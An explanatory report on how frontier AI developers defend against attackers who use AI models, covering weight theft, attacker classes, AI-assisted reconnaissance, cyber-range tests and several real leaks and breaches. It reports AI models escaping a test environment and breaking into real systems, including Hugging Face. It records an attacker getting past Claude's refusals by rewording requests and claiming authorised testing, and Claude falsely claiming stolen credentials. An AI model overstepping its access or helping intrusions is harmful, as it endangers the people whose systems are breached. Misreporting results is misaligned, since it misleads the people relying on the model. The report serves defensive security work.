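# How AI Developers Protect Themselves from Attackers Who Use AI Models

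## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write and debug software, and a model that can find faults in a program can also find the ones that would let an intruder in. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes growing evidence, most of it from the AI companies' own analyses, that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The developers are also attractive targets, and they have to defend themselves against attackers who may be using a competitor's model or the developer's own.

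How well AI developers protect themselves depends on operational security, the everyday practices that keep an organisation's secrets, accounts and systems from unauthorised people. Planning usually starts with a threat model, a statement of what the organisation wants to protect, from whom, and what it assumes those attackers can do.

### What a thief would want

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's safeguards or any monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described the weights as an AI company's crown jewels, and based much of its argument on cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost, by RAND's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is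 a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a frontier model takes up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a short document. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

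In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen training methods help a thief build the next several models, while stolen weights let the thief use only one. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good method can replace a great deal of hardware. Some of the most important ideas in the field are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

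Plans for unreleased models are harder to value. A rival who learned which line of research a developer had backed, and which it had dropped, could avoid months of unproductive work, but this knowledge quickly loses value once the model is released.

Criminals have an established method for exploiting customer data, so this threat requires less guesswork. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes intruders who go straight to a victim's databases. If the victim sells software to other firms, the intruders use the stolen records to reach those firms too. They then threaten to publish everything unless someone pays. One group breached a single software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. None of the victims in these cases was a frontier developer, but frontier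 developers also hold other people's data, including the code and documents that customers give their models.

Login credentials (passwords, access keys, the tokens that keep a user signed in) are valuable mainly for what they give access to. Anthropic reports one compromise that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers can also use stolen keys to AI services to run further attacks. One attacker did this for about three weeks with a victim's key, which presumably left the victim with the bill and some of the suspicion.

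### Core systems, peripheral systems and trust

Core systems hold weights, training code or the means to change them. Peripheral systems, such as website tools, forums, contractors' accounts and test environments, are not meant to hold any of these, but the developer owns or trusts them. Companies spend most of their security effort on the core, which is reasonable as long as the two kinds of system are actually separate.

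A system that holds nothing sensitive can still need protection because of the access it gives to other systems. Suppose a developer runs a public help forum and lets employees sign in with their company accounts through single sign-on, in which one login opens many services. The forum contains only questions and answers, so nobody guards it very closely. But each time an employee signs in, the forum receives proof of who that employee is. If other company services accept the same proof, whoever controls the forum can use it to enter those services as the employee.

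In an authorised test in July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron started from OpenAI's public help forum, got into staff accounts, and from there reached an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026) that the repository held no model weights.

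RAND's analysis of weight theft counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. By that measure, a break-in at the edge of the network can be serious even if the attacker takes nothing.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

A peripheral system can also matter because it holds valuable things that nobody meant to put there. In the best-known early example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The public learned of this more than a year later, from two anonymous sources who spoke to the New York Times. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024)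 reprints that account. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the intrusion is not believed to have exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

The claim about algorithms deserves some caution, because employees who discuss a new technique in a chat thread have in effect written part of it down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this their central problem. They argue that methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them in one place as it can with weights. It is still not publicly known whether the hacker obtained anything a competitor could have used.

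OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The two sources said this was because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and because the executives saw no threat to national security, since they took the hacker for someone acting privately and knew of no link to another country's government.

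After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) quotes a fuller statement in which OpenAI also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

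In defense of the hacked company's silence, the stakes did look lower in 2023. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society in someone else's hands. The hacked company's reasoning about the hacker is weaker. A private individual with no use for design secrets can sell them to a government or a company that can use them. The hacked company also gave no investigator a chance to check its belief that this person had no such ties.

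### Who the attackers are

OpenAI based its decision on a judgement about what sort of person had broken in, and threat models generally depend on similar judgements. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse unchanged, are roughly as follows.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
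|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
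| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The attackers in the lowest two classes are opportunists. They have no particular interest in AI companies and take whatever they find unprotected. The experts RAND consulted for the 2026 study thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because those attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

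Criminal groups choose targets that can pay. Insiders belong to the same class because RAND judged that a robust defence costs about the same against either. An insider has far less money and often less skill than a crime syndicate, but starts with legitimate access. The experts in the 2024 study disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Employees also leak information unintentionally, at conferences or over drinks. The experts in the 2026 study ranked human sources of this kind, together with bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, above every other threat to training methods.

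States can be patient, and the public knows less about them than about any other attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer that judged the danger only by published incidents would therefore underestimate it.

The table measures attackers by hours of skilled labour, which AI models supply. Anthropic describes a lone political hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. It says these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Anthropic picked these cases as its most notable and says they are not typical, so they show what a small attacker can now do but are very little evidence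 of how many attackers are doing it.

The table has no row for software agents, which are AI models that can run programs and take a long series of actions towards a goal. An agent that breaks into a system without a human telling it to has no budget or employer, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

### When the attacker's tool is the developer's own model

The phrase "using the developers' own models" can refer to any of three situations. An outsider can buy access to a model and use it against the company that sells it or against a rival. Someone inside a company can misuse the AI tools it gives its staff. A model under test can also break into systems without an attacker directing it. The defences against these have little in common.

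The Hacktron test is a clear example of an outsider attacking a developer with a rival's model, since the researchers used Anthropic's Claude against OpenAI. (第一财经 mentions that they also subscribed to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but credits the working attack to Claude.) There appears to be no publicly documented case of a real attack in which an outsider used a developer's own model against it.

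OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected China-based group that emailed some of the company's employees, posing as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attaching malicious software. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. While investigating the group's infrastructure, the company found ChatGPT accounts that the group was using to research software vulnerabilities, get help with scripts and word lures. Press accounts differ on whether the group also used OpenAI's tools for the emails to OpenAI's staff. ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks* reports that it did, whereas SC World's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers* treats the ChatGPT activity as separate. OpenAI's own text supports SC World's account. It lists lures for government employees and a job advertisement,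 and it doesn't link any ChatGPT session to the emails OpenAI's staff received.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because often only the developer can see both the attempted break-in and the attacker's conversations with its model, and the developer decides what to publish.

Distillation is a related practice, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Here the rival does use the developer's own model against it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude at their peak, through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which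 is also a reason to fear the theft of weights. A better-guarded internal network would not stop distillation, because the questions and answers pass through the same public interface that paying customers use.

Misuse of internal AI tools is mostly a worry about the future. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show employees material they don't have permission to open, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier developers are increasingly concerned about this. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an insider using such a tool to commit theft. But an outsider with a stolen login could do much the same as an insider. Hacktron's researchers read OpenAI's internal code through an employee's ChatGPT account.

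There are well-documented cases of AI models breaking into real systems while being tested. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had already compromised one of OpenAI's own systems. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes its models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a set of cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

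## How AI changes the search for weak points

Attackers usually have to find out what a company owns before they can break into it. They look for its websites, servers, employee accounts, public code and leaked passwords, then pick whatever looks weakest. Security staff call this stage reconnaissance. In AI-assisted reconnaissance, AI models do much of the finding and sorting. In the next stage, exploitation, the attacker uses a weakness to get in or to make a system do something its owner forbids. The two stages can overlap, as when an attacker tries a leaked password to see whether it still works.

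Automated scanners are much older than language models. An ordinary scanner sends the same probes to a long list of internet addresses and compares each reply with a catalogue of known faults. It is fast and almost free, but it recognises only the faults in that catalogue, and it leaves a person with a long list of results to sort. A language model can interpret a reply that no catalogue covers, look up the documentation for the software that sent it, and choose what to try next, often using the old scanners to do so. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies who relied overwhelmingly on freely available testing tools and whose own software mostly connected those tools to Claude.

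### What AI makes cheaper

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has them attack a simulated company network, a task it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. None of the four models finished the attack, and the cheapest made the least progress. But an attacker who only wants to know which systems deserve a closer look doesn't need a finished attack, and can afford to check many systems at these prices.

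Attackers can also run many searches at once and leave them running. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose reconnaissance ran in a continuous loop. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the system saved each round's findings and used them to add targets to the next round. A Russian-speaking attacker found an approach that worked on one AI vendor, then tried it on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adjusting it slightly for each.

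Models can read far more text and code than a person would have the patience for. Some of the criminals in the same report studied submissions to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, to learn about particular targets. The code repository that Hacktron's researchers reached inside OpenAI would interest a thief for the same reason, even with no weights in it. Not every large search relies on AI, though. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanning program to search them for embedded keys.

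Finally, AI changes how attackers combine minor flaws. Security teams tend to rank flaws one at a time and put off the minor ones, so a large company has many of them open at any moment. Two minor flaws can be serious together, such as a page that reveals employees' usernames and a login form that allows unlimited guesses. Fifty flaws make 1,225 possible pairs, and 2,000 make almost two million. No human team would check two million pairs. A model doesn't have to check them all either, but it can consider many more at once than a person can and follow up the few that look promising.

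### Why neglect used to offer some protection

Suppose a developer set up a server for a product demonstration three years ago and then forgot about it. No page links to it, it runs an odd mixture of software, and the engineer who configured it has left. Its obscurity would probably once have put attackers off, even though the server wasn't secure, because they would have needed hours to understand it and had poor odds of finding anything useful. Complexity helped in a similar way. If a company's access permissions were so tangled that its own staff couldn't tell who could open what, an intruder would struggle with them too.

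Obscurity protected systems because attackers had limited time to study them. Anthropic writes that AI makes obscure configurations clear and exploitable, and concludes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable. That is probably right for strange or badly documented systems that a patient reader could work out. AI changes less for a forgotten server with a well-known fault, because ordinary scanners could already find it. A system with no connection to the internet is still hard to find, even with a long search.

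### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 2,000 forgotten systems, each with a 0.2% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. Each system therefore has a 0.998 chance of being clean. If the attacker checks *n* systems, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.998ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

| Systems the attacker checks | Owner has not searched | Owner has already removed nine flaws in ten |
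|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 98.2% | 33.0% |

Suppose an organization has 2,000 systems, each with a 0.2% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. An attacker with time to check only 50 of them has a 9.5% chance of finding a way in. One who can check all 2,000 will almost certainly find one, although no individual system has become weaker. If the organization searches first and removes nine flaws in ten, each system's chance falls to 0.02%, but the attacker who checks them all still has about a one-in-three chance of finding a way in. The organization would have to remove 39 flaws in every 40 to bring that chance back down to 9.5%.

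The calculation assumes that the systems are independent, meaning that a flaw in one doesn't change the probability of a flaw in another. Real systems often share software, settings and administrators. Suppose the 2,000 systems are 40 groups of 50 identical copies. The attacker then gets only 40 independent chances, and the probability of finding at least one flaw falls from 98.2% to 7.7%. The average number of flawed systems is still four, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one system can use it to get into all 50 systems in that group.

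It also assumes that every check finds the flaw if there is one, but an attacker who misses half the flaws still has an 86% chance of finding at least one among 2,000 systems. Flaws missed in the owner's search are harder to account for. The 33% figure is too pessimistic if the owner and attacker use similar models, because they will tend to miss the same flaws, but too optimistic if the attacker comes back a few months later with a better model.

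Cisco's threat research group, Talos, recovered the files of a French-speaking criminal who had used AI to build a tool for stealing login credentials. The tool's target list held 9,180 systems, and the stolen material appears to come from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. The criminal had picked systems that seemed to run software with a known flaw, so the rate among randomly chosen forgotten systems could be much lower.

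### Tests in simulated networks

One of AISI's two measures of attacking skill uses short, self-contained problems, rated by how long a human expert would need to solve them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the longest problems that models solve 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. The figures for long problems are uncertain because AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good such models are.

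The second method uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten. These results are limited evidence about reconnaissance because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and AISI's experts had built in a chain of flaws for the model to find.

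AISI has since removed some of these limits. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, and the speed of progress surprised AISI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

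Zero Energy is the best public evidence that models can search for weak points on their own, because nobody had prepared a route for them to find. Humans set the goal and then did not intervene. However, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers should encounter refusals that AISI did not. The simulated network was also bounded, so solving Zero Energy doesn't directly show that a model can find one forgotten server among everything a company has ever put online.

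### The 2025 espionage campaign

In the best-known real case, Anthropic noticed in September 2025 that a group was using Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and spent ten days tracing the operation. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

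Human operators chose the targets. Claude then did the reconnaissance nearly on its own, against several targets at once. It listed their systems, studied how their logins worked and looked for weaknesses. In one successful break-in, it mapped the victim's whole internal network and picked out the valuable databases. The humans stepped in to approve the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing a way to exploit it, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

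Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each campaign. It gives no separate figure for reconnaissance. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. The estimate should be treated with caution because Anthropic could see what happened inside Claude but not what the operators did elsewhere, and because people had to design and build the system that gave Claude its instructions. Anthropic also cites the speed of the requests as evidence of autonomy. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A person couldn't sustain that rate, but an ordinary scanner could,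 so speed alone doesn't show that Claude was acting autonomously.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's results a year later suggest that the obstacle has shrunk, at least in simulations. A model that couldn't tell real access from imagined access would be unlikely to get through Zero Energy in every completed run.

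### Attackers who left their logs behind

Researchers have also studied attackers' conversations with AI models without relying on the companies that sell the models. In early 2026 an attacker took over someone else's server and ran Claude and Codex from it. The owner noticed, copied the attacker's files, and gave them to security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 sessions and finds evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when the researchers published.

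Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who delegated work to AI models, much of it reconnaissance. The attacker often gave Claude a vague instruction to look into a target, and Claude researched its exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and collected the data. In a file titled "Goldmine", Claude also ranked the victims by how much money their data might bring in. The attacker chose the targets and told the models that the work was authorised testing. Across all the sessions, Claude blocked the attacker nine times and Codex once, but rewording the request usually got past the block.

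This case shows that someone with little skill can break into real companies when a model does the searching. It doesn't show how often that works, because working out a success rate would require the number of companies the attacker tried as well as the fourteen successes. The logs contain no proof that the attacker made any money. The attacker was also careless, and at one point asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. More careful attackers don't leave their logs on other people's servers, so researchers see fewer such attackers.

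Cisco Talos collected similar logs from many attackers and reached a different conclusion about how much skill matters. In its study, first reported in August by Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked but did little, while experts used the same models to build powerful ones. One junior security tester had a model run more than 500 commands, including a search through about 1.9 million possible passwords, but the log contains no successful login. OALABS and Talos can both be right, because a novice may do well against neglected systems but badly against maintained ones.

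The widest sample comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was preparing tools, mostly malware, which accounted for 69% of the accounts. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers therefore used the model more to write code than to explore a target's systems. This was changing by the second half of that period, when listing the accounts on a system became more common and phishing became less common. The sample is not random, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

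### The owner's own search

A system's owner can look for every weak point that an attacker can. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes this case in *The Defender's Window*, a blog post published in the weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He concedes that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do to real systems, and sets out four lines of defence.

At OpenAI, Codex reviews code changes for security flaws and helps developers fix them before the code goes into use. Models make the first assessment of almost all security alerts, and OpenAI is starting to let them trigger some limited responses, while people keep the decisions with the largest consequences. Models also continuously look for routes an attacker could take through OpenAI's systems, such as accounts with more access than they need or one system that trusts another by accident. OpenAI also follows ordinary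 good practice by separating its networks, giving each account as little access as possible, and trying to ensure that several independent safeguards would have to fail together before anything catastrophic happened.

Brockman also describes asking ChatGPT, running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess his personal website, a simple site where he expected few problems. In about 15 minutes, it found 13 problems, including an outdated piece of third-party code and email settings that let other people forge messages from his address. He then asked it to fix them, which took about an hour and included moving the site to a different hosting service.

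The 13 issues Brockman describes show how much an owner can overlook, but they're weak evidence about the security of a company. He writes that many of them probably weren't exploitable by themselves. He also owned the whole site, could approve any change immediately, and had no customers who would complain if it went down for an afternoon. Because anyone could use the same model, an outsider could have run much of the same search.

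### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Brockman thinks AI may shift the economics of security in the defenders' favour. Owners can start searching for flaws before a system is online, and they can give a model the source code, settings and internal documents that an attacker has to guess at or steal. Once the owner fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. Brockman also expects models to write new code with fewer flaws and to produce mathematical proofs that certain flaws are absent, which has been too laborious for people to do at scale.

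Owners can also tune their searches over time. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes how Figma, a design software company, had people label the false alarms in eight weeks of its AI reviewer's output. The share of the reviewer's warnings that were right then rose from 15% to 80%. An attacker who keeps switching between unfamiliar targets can't easily tune a search this way.

Defenders may also have better models than attackers for a while. The developers restrict some of their most capable cyber models to approved users, and AISI estimates that the models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Defenders can search a great many systems in that time, though they may not be able to repair them.

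The argument that AI favors defenders is weakest on repair. A model can find a flaw in minutes, but then somebody has to confirm it, work out which team owns the system, write a fix, check that nothing else breaks, and install it. If the flaw is in another company's software, the system's owner may have to wait for that company to fix it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that cost, a lack of staff and the difficulty of fitting a fix into existing systems can delay or prevent security measures, even when the fix already exists. There seems to be no public figure for how long frontier developers take to repair the flaws they find.

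At Brockman's rate of 13 findings per site, a hypothetical company with 2,000 similar sites would have 26,000 findings. Models could do all the searching in an afternoon if enough of them ran at once. If a person then spent five minutes reviewing each finding, the reviews would take about 2,170 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Brockman writes that OpenAI doesn't want its tools simply to produce more findings for people to check, and he recommends using models to sort the backlog and draft the fixes. He would still have people review changes with serious consequences, which are the slow ones to review.

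Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. A failed break-in usually wastes a little of their computing time and may alert the victim, whereas a bad fix can take a service offline for its customers. Attackers can also automate their own repairs. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had started to recognise its malware, and rebuilt the malware until those products no longer recognised it. Criminals also race to use known flaws before their victims install the fix, so publishing a fix can help attackers whose victims are slow to install it.

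The defender's advantage is also smallest for the systems described at the start of this section. A company can't easily give a model the source code and settings of a server that it has forgotten. It can search for its own systems from the outside, as an attacker would, but then it loses most of the advantage of owning them. It has the same problem with a contractor's laptop or a supplier's software, which it may have no right to inspect.

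OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the models that they recommend to defenders, and both have to explain why they keep releasing models that attackers can use. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful in an attack also make it crucial for defence. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which side gains more. Defenders do seem to have an advantage when a developer writes its own code and can check it before release. For older systems and systems that belong to someone else, the advantage depends on how quickly the owner can find and fix weak points. So far, the public evidence about finding them is much better than the evidence about fixing them.

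This makes the last of Brockman's four lines of defence more important than it sounds, because it still works when an attacker finds a flaw before the owner does. In the worked example, an attacker had a 33% chance of finding a way in after the owner's clean-up. If the attacker needed a second flaw to reach anything valuable, and had an independent 33% chance of finding it, the overall chance would fall to about 11%. Single sign-on can undo that protection, because one stolen login may get the attacker past both layers.

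## Publishing systems and cloud storage

Attackers looking for weak points sometimes find files that the owner has made public by mistake, which anyone can download without breaking in. Several AI developers have made this mistake, often in the software that publishes their websites or in the cloud storage where they keep large files.

### How files become public without a break-in

A content management system, or CMS, is software for running a website without writing its code. An employee types a post into it, uploads pictures and PDFs, and publishes the page when it's ready. A cloud storage bucket is a container for files on computers that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Each file in a bucket has its own web address, and the owner's settings determine whether everyone or only people with permission can open it. A CMS often keeps its uploads in a bucket,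 because visitors' browsers have to be able to reach them.

If a system makes uploaded files public unless staff set them to private, an outsider who knows or guesses a file's address can fetch it before any page links to it. This includes unpublished drafts that staff may think are hidden. Some systems also give a list of their files to anyone who requests it, so the outsider doesn't have to guess.

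A public default also makes mistakes hard to notice. Suppose a company uploads 3,000 confidential files over several years, and staff forget to change the setting for 1% of them. That exposes 30 files, while the website looks normal. With a private default, staff would instead forget to make public some files that visitors need, and somebody would soon complain about missing pictures on the website.

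Private defaults don't prevent every exposure. This Week in Security's *AI can find bugs and flaws, but don't forget the cybersecurity basics* describes a company that left a million passports, driving licences and selfies in a public Amazon storage bucket, even though making a bucket public takes several steps.

### Anthropic's unpublished files

On 26 March 2026, the magazine Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could read close to 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic kept all the content for its website in a central store that required no login. Its off-the-shelf content management system made every upload public unless the user chose otherwise. Anyone with the technical knowledge could also request information about the files from the store.

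Accounts differ slightly on who found the files. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) says that two researchers, Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately located and reviewed documents from the store. Pauwels made the count of nearly 3,000. Quartz reports that Nolan identified the data and that both researchers assessed it at Fortune's request. It is not publicly known how long the files had been open or whether anyone else had downloaded them.

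Most of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos, but a few were more sensitive. One PDF described a private retreat for the heads of large European companies at an English country house, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend. It didn't name the other guests. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

The most newsworthy file was a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic had finished training it and planned to place it in a new tier, Capybara, above its Opus models in ability and price. In the draft, the company called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give organisations early access to the model so they could strengthen their code first.

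Anthropic closed public access to the store after Fortune contacted the company, and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. It blamed the exposure on "human error in the CMS configuration", which it said was unrelated to its AI tools. It described the material as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

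That description fits all of the reporters' and researchers' accounts. "Human error" is a less complete explanation because, although somebody forgot a setting, the company had also chosen, or at least accepted, a system in which that mistake was enough to publish a confidential file.

### The source code of Claude Code

Five days after Fortune's report, the public learned of a second exposure. An update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which customers install on their own computers, accidentally included a debugging file that linked the program's compressed code back to the original source code. Companies that keep their source code private usually distribute a compressed version, which a computer can run but a person can barely read.

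Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Trend Micro, a security company, writes that the file itself contained the source code and that copies of the corresponding material were in a publicly accessible storage bucket. Both accounts describe a software packaging mistake combined with storage that outsiders could access.

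Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted the code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, on the social network X. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic promptly removed the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. How long the package had been available therefore hardly mattered, because Anthropic could no longer withdraw the code.

The code was for a harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, connects it to tools and restricts some of what it does. The code also contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had apparently built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away.

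Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports Paz's view that someone had probably taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards let the file through, which is arguably more worrying than one employee's shortcut. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

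The company is right that nobody broke in, but that mostly affects who is to blame. A competitor or an attacker can read the code equally well whether it got out through a breach or a mistake. Axios wrote that the leak added to questions about operational security at a company that markets itself as the safety-first lab.

### Earlier exposures at Microsoft and DeepSeek

Other companies had previously exposed more dangerous material. In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that other people could download image-recognition models, but the link gave access to the entire storage account. In June 2023, the cloud security firm Wiz found that the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages (*38TB of data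 accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*).

The account was private and would have looked private to an administrator who checked, but the link gave access anyway. The link had worked for almost three years, and someone had extended its expiry date to 2051. Microsoft's scanner had flagged it, but Microsoft (2023) admits that it wrongly dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Better searching would not have helped unless someone had also acted on the result.

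Microsoft disabled the link within two days of Wiz's report and said that the exposure involved no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. However, the link also let outsiders change or delete files. Microsoft was giving the models away, so there was no point in stealing them, but an attacker could have hidden malicious code in them. Other researchers would then have downloaded that code from a source they trusted.

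DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, left a database open to the internet without a password in January 2025. Wiz, a security company, found it within minutes of starting to map DeepSeek's public systems with ordinary methods. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems, and anyone who found it could take full control of it. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but that doesn't show when the database became reachable. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure on 31 January.

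Wiz deliberately stopped before testing how much further the access went, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have reached DeepSeek's core systems. Wiz thought an attacker might have been able to gain wider access inside the company. The stolen keys alone could have helped an attacker do that.

### A survey of leaked keys

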